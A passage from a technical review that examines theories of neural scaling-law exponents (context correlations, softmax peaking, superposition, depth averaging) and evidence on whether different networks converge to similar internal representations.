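The other property is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, one can compare how often they appear n positions apart with how often they would by chance. The differences form a matrix whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. This value also falls as a power law, n^(−β).

A network never sees the true correlations, only their frequencies in P training tokens. By the central limit theorem, these frequencies have random errors proportional to P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n rises above the noise only when n^(−β) exceeds P^(−1/2), up to a constant. This requires P to be at least proportional to n^(2β). The longest context the network can use is therefore

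n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to make good use of every token within n*, its loss stays close to the conditional entropy at that distance. Substituting n* into the first power law gives

L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The architecture does not appear in this exponent, but it does affect how quickly the network learns to use the available context. Suppose the loss from imperfect use of a given stretch of context falls as P^(−δ). The overall exponent is then the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Once δ is larger, its exact value can affect the coefficient but not the exponent. An architecture therefore belongs to the class if δ is greater than γ/(2β), which researchers can check for each new architecture.

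Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and n-gram models (which predict from counts of short phrases) to fail this test, because the number of possible contexts grows rapidly with n and these learners can't generalize across them quickly enough. Deep convolutional networks and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, may belong to the class. There could also be a better class, since convolutional networks beat the predicted exponent on artificial data with a simple hierarchy by applying the same operation at every position.

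### Tests on two corpora

The theory requires values of γ and β for real text. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated them from TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They got β by counting pairs of tokens. Almost every long context occurs only once, so they couldn't get γ by counting. Instead, they trained networks on as much text as possible, measured the loss separately for each context length, and fitted a power law to the shorter lengths.

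| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much text and removes a fifth of the excess loss.

γ comes from trained networks, so it could have reflected the networks instead of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this with two versions of GPT-2, a small Llama, the state-space model Mamba, and infini-gram, which predicts by looking up matching passages. The results agreed, but the tests of the scaling exponent itself used only transformers.

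For those tests, they trained a separate network on each amount of text and tuned it to the lowest possible loss. The eight smallest amounts gave exponents of 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText (95 percent intervals), both within the predicted ranges.

The theory also predicts that the curves of loss against P for different context lengths will collapse onto a single curve when rescaled. Longer contexts need more data before their curves bend toward H_n. On TinyStories, the curve for eight tokens should need 39 times as much text to reach the same stage as the curve for one token. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided P by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves nearly coincided. The match got visibly worse when they moved β outside its error range. This is good evidence that more data lowers the loss mainly by lengthening the usable context, because the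 same two exponents align all the curves.

One network, the Llama-style model on TinyStories, only partly fits. Its curves collapse best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

They also tested the assumption about fast learning. They fitted δ for a GPT-2-style network on TinyStories at context lengths of up to 12 tokens, using only data well past the point where each length became usable. Every value was larger than 0.185.

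These tests cover contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000. WikiText's correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. If the theory is right, the exponent for WikiText should change once there is enough data for models to use longer contexts.

The fits also underestimate both γ and the measured scaling exponent. The formula describes the excess over H_∞, but the fits use the total loss, which amounts to setting H_∞ to zero. The two exponents can still agree, because the loss would follow the conditional entropy at n* even if neither curve were a pure power law. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the particular values 0.185 and 0.141.

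### One-third from softmax

Liu and Gore combine results from three papers, each of which derives one exponent. The exponent for training time comes from the last step of a language model's computation. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is 148 times as likely. To give one token a probability near 1, the network has to score it far above the others.

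Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that building up these leads can slow training to a power law. They trained a one-layer student network to reproduce the probabilities of a one-layer teacher network. The student soon learned roughly the right pattern of weights, and after that, training mostly multiplied its scores by a growing factor, s.

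Suppose the teacher is always nearly certain. The student then makes most of its errors on inputs where its two highest scores are almost tied. After scaling by s, only original gaps smaller than about 1/s still count as near-ties. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and each costs about the same amount of loss, so

L ∝ 1/s

Gradient descent changes s in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². If τ is training time, then

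ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

This gives s ∝ τ^(1/3) and therefore L ∝ τ^(−1/3). Training for eight times as long doubles s and halves the loss. (Liu and colleagues reach the same result with an expansion from statistical physics, in which 1/s acts as a temperature.)

The frequency of near-ties affects only the coefficient, not the exponent. The exponent of 1/3 depends on one mild assumption about the data, that gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones. If the frequency of gaps instead fell to zero in proportion to their size, the same calculation would give L ∝ 1/s² and an exponent of 1/2. The exponent stayed near 1/3 when Liu and colleagues gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a network to classify handwritten digits.

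The law holds only while the student's scores are spread widely enough to give peaked probabilities but much less widely than the teacher's. For a vocabulary of realistic size, this range begins at a spread of about 4.55. Liu and colleagues estimate that matching the entropy of real text takes a spread of at least 6.87. That is only 1.5 times as large, which corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase in training time. The law may therefore not hold over a wide range, though the comparison is rough because real logits have a more complicated structure than the model assumes.

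The evidence from trained language models is better than that estimate suggests. Liu and Gore fitted four Pythia models with the exponent free and got values from 0.31 to 0.37, with training time defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Liu and colleagues found similar scaling in the Olmo models.

They also measured the spread of Pythia's logits. It grew with an exponent close to 1/3, as the theory predicts, and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation above can't explain this later stage, because it relies on growth in s to reduce the loss. In the small model, Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding weight decay, which limits the size of the weights. They think the weights keep rotating toward better directions, but have not derived an exponent for that process.

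### One over width from overlapping features

A layer of width m can represent m features without interference by giving each a direction perpendicular to the others. Language models need to represent far more features than that, so they use directions that overlap slightly, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then produces a faint false signal for others.

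The interference follows from geometry, because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A careful arrangement can't do much better when there are far more features than dimensions. For example, with 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of at least 0.00022, which is close to the random average of 1/4,096, or 0.00024. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, it falls as 1/m.

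In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and reconstructs the list. They controlled the amount of superposition by pushing weights toward zero or toward a fixed length, and they varied how quickly feature frequency fell from the most common feature to the rarest.

With little superposition, the data determined the exponent. The network represented only the most common features, so the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−q), with q above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(q−1)), where m is the network's width. At q = 1.2, halving the loss requires a network 32 times as wide.

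With strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, so doubling the network's width roughly halved the loss. This held whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. But when the frequencies were very unequal, with q above about 1.5, the exponent rose to 2(q−1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive where the change occurs. Results from the same experiment can therefore fit either kind of theory, depending on how much the features overlap.

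Language models appear to be in the regime where the exponent is 1. In four families of openly released models, the squared overlaps between the output weights for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies have a q close to 1, though the features inside a network need not have the same frequencies as tokens. The fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. But this fit can't isolate the effect of width, because the wider models were also deeper. Liu and colleagues suggest that depth might contribute a similar term, which would leave the combined exponent near 1.

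### One over depth from averaging

The proposed mechanism for depth is the averaging of errors described earlier, which makes the loss proportional to 1/ℓ in a network of ℓ layers. If the layers instead follow a smooth path in small steps, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². Independent errors of that size add up to about √ℓ/ℓ², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) tests which description fits language models by tracking how each layer of Pythia changes a token's representation. The first and last layers rotated it by almost a right angle. The layers between them made small rotations of similar size, which shrank in deeper models roughly as 1/ℓ. Both descriptions predict this. But successive layers changed the representation in nearly unrelated directions, whereas changes along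 a smooth path should point in similar directions.

They also trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. The depth exponent was close to 1 when every layer of the teacher had different random weights. When the teacher's layers were all identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 during training. An exponent of 1 can therefore also come from smooth layers that haven't finished training. The exponent stayed near 1 longest when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked, as they are in language. The unrelated directions of Pythia's corrections are therefore more informative than the exponent.

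### From width and depth to size and compute

The number of weights in a transformer is approximately N = 12m²ℓ. For a fixed N, the best shape minimizes c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ, where c_m and c_ℓ are the coefficients for width and depth. At the minimum,

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

Width and depth should therefore each grow as N^(1/3). The two terms are proportional to 1/m and 1/ℓ, so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3).

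Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where D is the number of tokens processed. If D is proportional to training time, the reducible loss is c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). At a fixed C, it is smallest when the two terms are equal. N and D then both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute.

Converting the exponent for time into an exponent for data requires another assumption, because training time depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps, and both tend to change in larger runs. Liu and Gore note that the best learning rate grows roughly as the square root of the batch size, the number of tokens processed per step. If the batch size grew as the square root of D, training time would grow only as D^(3/4), and the exponent for data would be 1/4 even though the exponent for time was still 1/3.

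Liu and Gore tested the formulas on the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and data, and Farseer comes from a 2025 scaling study. The table gives the exponents from fits that treated them as free parameters.

| Data | Width | Depth | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
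| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The fit to about 200 runs comes from Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, and the others from Liu and Gore. Overall, the values are close to the theory, and a depth exponent of 3 is clearly too large. But some values differ from the theory by more than their errors. The model-size exponent for Farseer is more than three standard errors below 1/3. The two Chinchilla fits use reconstructions of the same experiment, yet their data exponents differ by four times the stated error. The stated errors don't account for the choice of which runs to include.

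Liu and Gore discarded the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total, arguing that the power laws apply only after enough training. They chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest uncertainties in a fit with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values. This favors runs that agree with the theory, so the later fits with free exponents aren't a fully independent check of the theory.

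For Pythia, the evidence for the width and depth terms comes from only six models, and Liu and Gore consider it less conclusive than the evidence for time. In Farseer, the two terms can't be separated because width is always proportional to depth.

The derivation predicts that the compute-optimal model size grows as C^(1/2), which agrees well with the results of C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer. This agreement doesn't test the value 1/3, though, because any equal exponents for model size and data would give C^(1/2).

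### Power laws without power-law data

A network can follow a power law even when its data contain none. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on random walks. They connected 8,192 points at random, each to about 13 others, and generated sequences by repeatedly stepping to a random neighbor. The transformers had to predict the next point, which depends only on the current one. Neither the connections nor the correlations between steps follow a power law.

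The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and data, with far smaller fitting errors than the best exponential curves. This result counts against the older view that the data must determine the form of scaling laws. The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because a longer context can't improve the prediction.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They used sequences that preserved only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in real text, then text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real text. The table gives average exponents for two-layer networks.

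| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Adjacent token pairs from real text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size halves as the data get closer to language, and the exponent for dataset size falls by almost as much. Liu and Gore cite this work as support for their view because the power laws appear even without power-law data. But the exponents also change with the data, which is inconsistent with a single set of fixed values.

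Real text is a fairer test of the one-third law than the random walk, which moves to each of 13 neighbors with equal probability and so has no strongly favored next step. On real text, the data exponent was 0.41 with two layers and 0.36 with four. It was 0.51 in another two-layer experiment, which used longer contexts, larger batches and a different rule for scaling the weights and learning rates. These networks may be too small or too shallow to show the final exponent, but their results don't single out 1/3.

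Barkeshli and colleagues also reanalyzed the Chinchilla runs. A single formula fitted to all model sizes gave exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41. The separate fits had about one-sixth the mean squared error, but they used many more adjustable constants. The same runs can therefore support either a common exponent near 1/3 or one that varies with model size, depending on the formula.

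### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues may describe different stages of training. Early on, a network's probabilities are fairly flat, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the statistics of the text determine how fast the loss falls. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the loss follows the one-third law. Such a change would resemble the crossover in ionic fluids.

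The two theories are hard to compare because they vary different things. For Liu and Gore, the main variable is training time, and each step normally uses new text. Cagnetta and colleagues vary the amount of text and tune every network so that compute doesn't limit it. A network trained to its best possible loss on a small corpus has little data but isn't at an early stage of training, and its probabilities may be sharply peaked. Measuring the logits of such networks would show whether they are in the flat regime that the proposal requires.

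Part of the disagreement could also come from the irreducible loss. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. If the true exponent were 1/3, a slope of 0.185 would mean that 55 percent of the loss was reducible, and a slope of 0.141 would mean 42 percent. So two corpora could have the same exponent but different slopes. Liu, Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, using a fit without an irreducible loss term. The Chinchilla study included the term and got 0.28.

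A curve with a positive irreducible loss should also flatten as the data increase. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls from about 0.19 for the first five points to 0.16 for the first twelve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some flattening even without an irreducible loss, because the usable context eventually reaches the network's maximum context length. On WikiText, the exponent doesn't fall. The irreducible loss may therefore explain some of the gap between the theories, but we can't tell how much from the published fits.

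### An experiment to separate the theories

A decisive experiment would need at least two corpora with clearly different values of γ/(2β) but equally peaked next-token probabilities. Researchers would train the same architectures on both, vary the amount of distinct text separately from the number of training steps, and fit the irreducible loss along with the exponents. The theories make different predictions for several changes:

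| Change | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|
| A corpus with a larger γ/(2β) | The exponent for data rises | The exponent stays near 1/3 |
| More training steps on the same text | The loss levels off at a limit set by the usable context | The loss can keep falling if the text is varied enough |
| Less predictable targets, with the same context | The exponent for data stays the same | The one-third law covers a shorter range or disappears |

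Researchers could make the targets less predictable by replacing a share of them with random tokens and leaving the context unchanged. This weakens the correlations at every distance by the same factor, so β doesn't change and γ should change little, but it limits how confident the network's predictions should become.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu, Gore and colleagues, 2026) already reports a similar experiment for depth. The team varied the spectrum of the data and the type of attention independently. Their networks received example inputs with numerical labels and had to predict the label of a new input. One version used ordinary attention, in which softmax lets a layer concentrate on a few relevant examples. The other used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and can't completely ignore irrelevant examples.

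In the easier task, the network only had to find the matching example and copy its label. With linear attention, the loss fell as a power of depth, and the exponent changed with the spectrum. The network learned the strongest patterns in the first few layers and needed many more for the weak ones. With softmax attention, a single layer solved the task.

In the harder task, the correct answer was the average label of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell approximately as 1/depth for every spectrum tested, while the coefficient and the final loss depended on the spectrum. Liu and Gore predict this pattern, in which the data affect the coefficients but not the exponents.

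However, the design makes this result easier to obtain. In the main experiment with softmax, every layer sees the same unchanged examples, and the network's output is the average of the layers' predictions. The 1/depth term therefore follows whenever the error shared by the layers and the differences between their errors settle to constant values. Peng and colleagues did see signs of the same scaling in networks closer to ordinary transformers. No task produced power laws with both kinds of attention, so the tasks may explain part of the contrast. A stricter test would use one task on which both networks keep improving with depth.

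## Whether different networks arrive at similar representations

A loss curve describes a network with one number at each scale. Researchers have also compared the representations inside networks, and many report that these become more alike as networks improve. The degree of similarity depends heavily on how it is measured and on the training data. In several tests, networks trained on the same kind of data have very similar representations, while those of image models and text models are much less alike.

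### Comparing networks with different coordinates

Researchers compare two networks' representations by giving both networks the same inputs and comparing how each arranges those inputs in its activation space. They can't compare the activations neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different widths, and even two runs of one architecture can distribute the same information differently across their neurons.

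Suppose network A encodes a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (−0.6, 0.8), while network B encodes them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). B's encodings are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so every input has different coordinates in the two networks. But the inner product of two encodings, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0 for dog and truck, and −0.6 for cat and truck in both networks. Rotation doesn't change the table of inner products for all pairs of inputs, which is called the similarity matrix, or kernel.

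Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such matrices, K and L. It first measures every encoding from the average encoding, and then computes

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if the two sets of encodings are uncorrelated.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap uses only the closest pairs. For each input, each network gives a list of the k inputs with the closest encodings. The score is the fraction of entries the two lists share, averaged over all inputs. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, if the networks are unrelated, each input on one list has a 10 in 999 chance of being on the other, so the chance score is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is sixteen times that, but it still means the networks share an average of only 1.6 neighbors in 10.

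### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, including different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond to images and captions in the hypothesis.

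Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, both transformers and convolutional networks, by neighbor overlap on 1,000 photographs. They also tested the models on 19 other image tasks, and the models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But 49 of the 78 were small convolutional networks, each trained on a different data set, and some of the data sets were synthetic. The weaker models may have differed from one another partly because they were trained on different data.

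They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They scored each pair of models by the highest neighbor overlap between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Language models that predicted text better had representations more like those of the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They chose neighbor overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they argue that the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

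Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

They also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealized world of discrete events. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. In the idealized world, the best such network gives events a and b encodings whose inner product equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

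PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Two events that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict have a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of ln 8, or about 2.08. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities of events occurring together are the same for images and text, so image and text networks learn the same similarities. Real images and captions don't correspond one to one, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and it's hard to see how a photograph could express a belief in freedom of speech.

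Researchers still disagree about what the networks would be converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic account, arguing that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. For example, suppose a network responds the same way to dogs and to foxes at dusk. It may be representing dogs and making mistakes, or representing a wider category that includes both. Two networks that respond this way would match in either case.

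### Corrections for the size of the network

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that CKA is too high when the encodings have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For independent Gaussian encodings with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d), so 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs give about 0.5 instead of 0. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is smaller. Neighbor overlap has the same chance level at any width.

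Depth also raises the scores if researchers report only the best match between layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their images, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and raised the zero of the scale to a level that shuffled data rarely exceed.

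Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge to shared local neighborhoods but not to a shared global structure, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, some global trend may remain, since the corrected correlation for CKA is still 0.45.

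*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each representation, it connects all 1,024 items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links with the smallest total length, and then counts how many links two representations share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968.

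The tree partly reflects local structure, though. It always links each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A close match with neighbor overlap is therefore unsurprising.

They also compared distances, giving each shared link or neighbor less credit the more its length differed between the two representations. When a 10 percent mismatch earned about two-fifths of full credit, the average scores fell to 39 percent of their original value for neighbors and 35 percent for the tree. Under stricter settings, the scores also rose less with model size. Larger networks therefore agree more on which items are close to each other, but much less on how close they are.

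### Larger samples

With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same test items but searched for neighbors in much larger collections. The overlap between the neighbors in the vision model DINOv2 and those in a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008, or one neighbor in 125, with 15 million. That is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbors in the vision model may be other cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car.

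Scores do not always fall as the collection grows. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between image and text models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, to 1 percent of the collection. For 15 million items, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbors, which can reveal agreement on broad categories but not on details. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) warns that scores computed with different sample sizes and values of k are hard to compare.

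The trend with language ability also depended on the choice of k. With a million items, it vanished at k = 10 and returned when k was 1 percent of the items. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to 55 language models, including recent ones. When they plotted alignment with DINOv2 against scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models departed from the earlier trend and their alignment leveled off. When they used measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued.

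They also tested photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, with captions of up to 500 words. Here they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the rankings. Vision models from two different families scored about 0.82. Six language models scored 0.94 to 0.98 with one another even when ordering items within a single category. Comparisons between image and text models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the level for vision models, and captions longer than 100 to 250 words didn't raise the score.

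Comparisons within one modality matter most for architecture independence, because the networks receive the same inputs. These comparisons show much closer agreement than those between images and text. But most of these models are transformers, so the high scores mainly show that representations agree despite differences in size and training.

### Shared training data

Large models train on overlapping material from the internet, which could explain much of their agreement. Training networks on unrelated data would test this. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) cites an experiment by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which such networks didn't align at all.

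Networks trained on different data sets of the same general kind can develop compatible representations. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected the early layers of a vision network trained on ImageNet to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places. They joined the two with a simple learned map, and the combined network still performed well. The data sets probably need to have some structure in common for this to work.

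*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in architecture, input format and training task. Their representations align significantly, and the alignment increases as the models perform better. Yet in the chemistry experiments by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the scaling exponents of four architectures differed by a factor of almost three. Networks could approach a common representation at very different rates, so similar representations would not imply a shared exponent.

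### Matching images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave different models the same starting noise and generated images with a procedure that added no further randomness. They used a network that detects copies to measure how often two models produced nearly the same image. Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, even the least similar pair matched for 70 percent of the starting noise samples. The seven included a transformer and several U-Nets, which are convolutional networks.

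When the training set was small, large models memorized its images and reproduced them, so their outputs agreed. The models' outputs still agreed with a large training set, although the images they generated were new.

The likely reason is that removing noise has a single best answer. Many original images could have led to a given noisy image, and the best guess is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. This average depends on the distribution of images but not on the architecture. Any two networks that come close to it will turn the same noise into similar images. The training of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, doesn't determine which noise should produce which image, and their outputs didn't match.

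However, this agreement is between outputs, and two networks can compute the same function with different representations. The agreement was also weaker when Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of an image. Models with the same type of architecture still agreed, but U-Nets and transformers agreed much less with each other. One possible reason they give is that this task produces intermediate images unlike those in training.

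### Language statistics and the circle of months

The statistics of the data can also determine representations. Language models encode the twelve months as points around a circle, in calendar order. The same circle appears in word embeddings, which are much simpler models built only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

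In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. January and March are related in the same way as June and August. A table of co-occurrences with this symmetry can always be broken down into sine and cosine patterns, whatever its exact entries. If the association weakens steadily with time, the two strongest patterns give month j the coordinates

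cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12)

up to a common factor. These twelve points lie on a circle. Weaker patterns with higher frequencies add ripples to it.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so the rest of the vocabulary still carries the seasonal pattern. In their model, the strength of this pattern grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of month-to-month entries stays fixed at 144. The effect of changing those entries therefore fades as the vocabulary grows, much like the effect of an irrelevant detail in physics.

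The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence for language models is that their representations match the predictions. Language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### How training can select one representation

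Data alone can't determine every detail of a representation. Suppose a hidden layer contains two numbers. If we multiply the first by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the network's output stays the same. But inputs that differ in the first number are now much farther apart, so the similarity matrix changes.

Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions. Changes of this kind give these networks infinitely many solutions with the same loss but different representations. Ordinary training nevertheless favors some of them. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, behaves approximately as if it minimized

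loss + η × (average squared gradient)

where η is the learning rate. The second term varies among solutions with equal loss. Minimizing it selects a single arrangement of the inputs, up to rotation and overall scale. Two networks of different widths and depths, trained on differently transformed versions of the same inputs, then have a CKA of exactly 1 between every pair of layers. The theorem comes from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). It doesn't rely on any of the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed, because all of these solutions compute the same function.

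The alignment fails if each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack, if the networks learn differently transformed versions of the target, or if training uses weight decay, which is part of AdamW. The theorem therefore doesn't cover typical language-model training, and Ziyin and Chuang note that CKA in real models is only around 0.2.

### What identical predictions guarantee

Identifiability results show when a network's predictions determine its representation. A language model usually computes the logit of token y as the inner product of a final representation f(x), which depends on the preceding text x, and an output vector g(y). For two tokens y₁ and y₂,

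ln [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

If two networks always assign the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be equal in both for every pair of tokens. If the vocabulary is varied enough, one network's f must then be a linear transformation of the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a general version of this in 2021.

A linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which changes distances and can change which items are neighbors. Even identical predictions therefore don't guarantee a high CKA or neighbor overlap. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), many comparison methods implicitly make the stronger assumption that networks reverse the process that generated the data and so recover its hidden variables.

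### Shared encodings and universality in physics

A fluid and a magnet share critical exponents although their microstructures differ. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that networks will agree in their internal representations, the analogue of microstructure, which is more than universality in physics requires. But similarity scores don't depend on which neuron carries which information, so networks could score highly without having any matching neurons or circuits.

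Image and text models come closest to universality in physics, where systems agree at large scale and differ in the details. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, RSA between the two modalities reached 0.75, and adding the weaker patterns lowered it to 0.55. The division isn't clean, because image and text models also agree within single categories. Their agreement there was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models, a larger share than for all items together. Koepke and colleagues also don't derive the large-scale agreement from a fixed point, and common categories in the training data could produce it without one.

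Models of the same modality also agree on fine details, which fits convergent evolution better than universality. The models may be similar because they solve the same problem, as the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates do.

The calendar result has a different parallel in physics, where dimension and symmetry help determine a magnet's universality class. They also shape how a network arranges words. Months form a closed loop because the calendar repeats, historical years form an open curve, and the names of US states form a rough map. But in the network these properties come from the data, and the architecture hardly seems to matter. A network trained on text with different statistics would learn a different arrangement.

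To establish a universality class, researchers would also need to show that differences between architectures shrink with scale, and at what rate. An increase in neighbor overlap to 0.16 doesn't show whether it would reach 1. The overlap between image and text models has leveled off with recent language models, which suggests that it may stop far short of 1.

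## Whether the same features and circuits recur across networks

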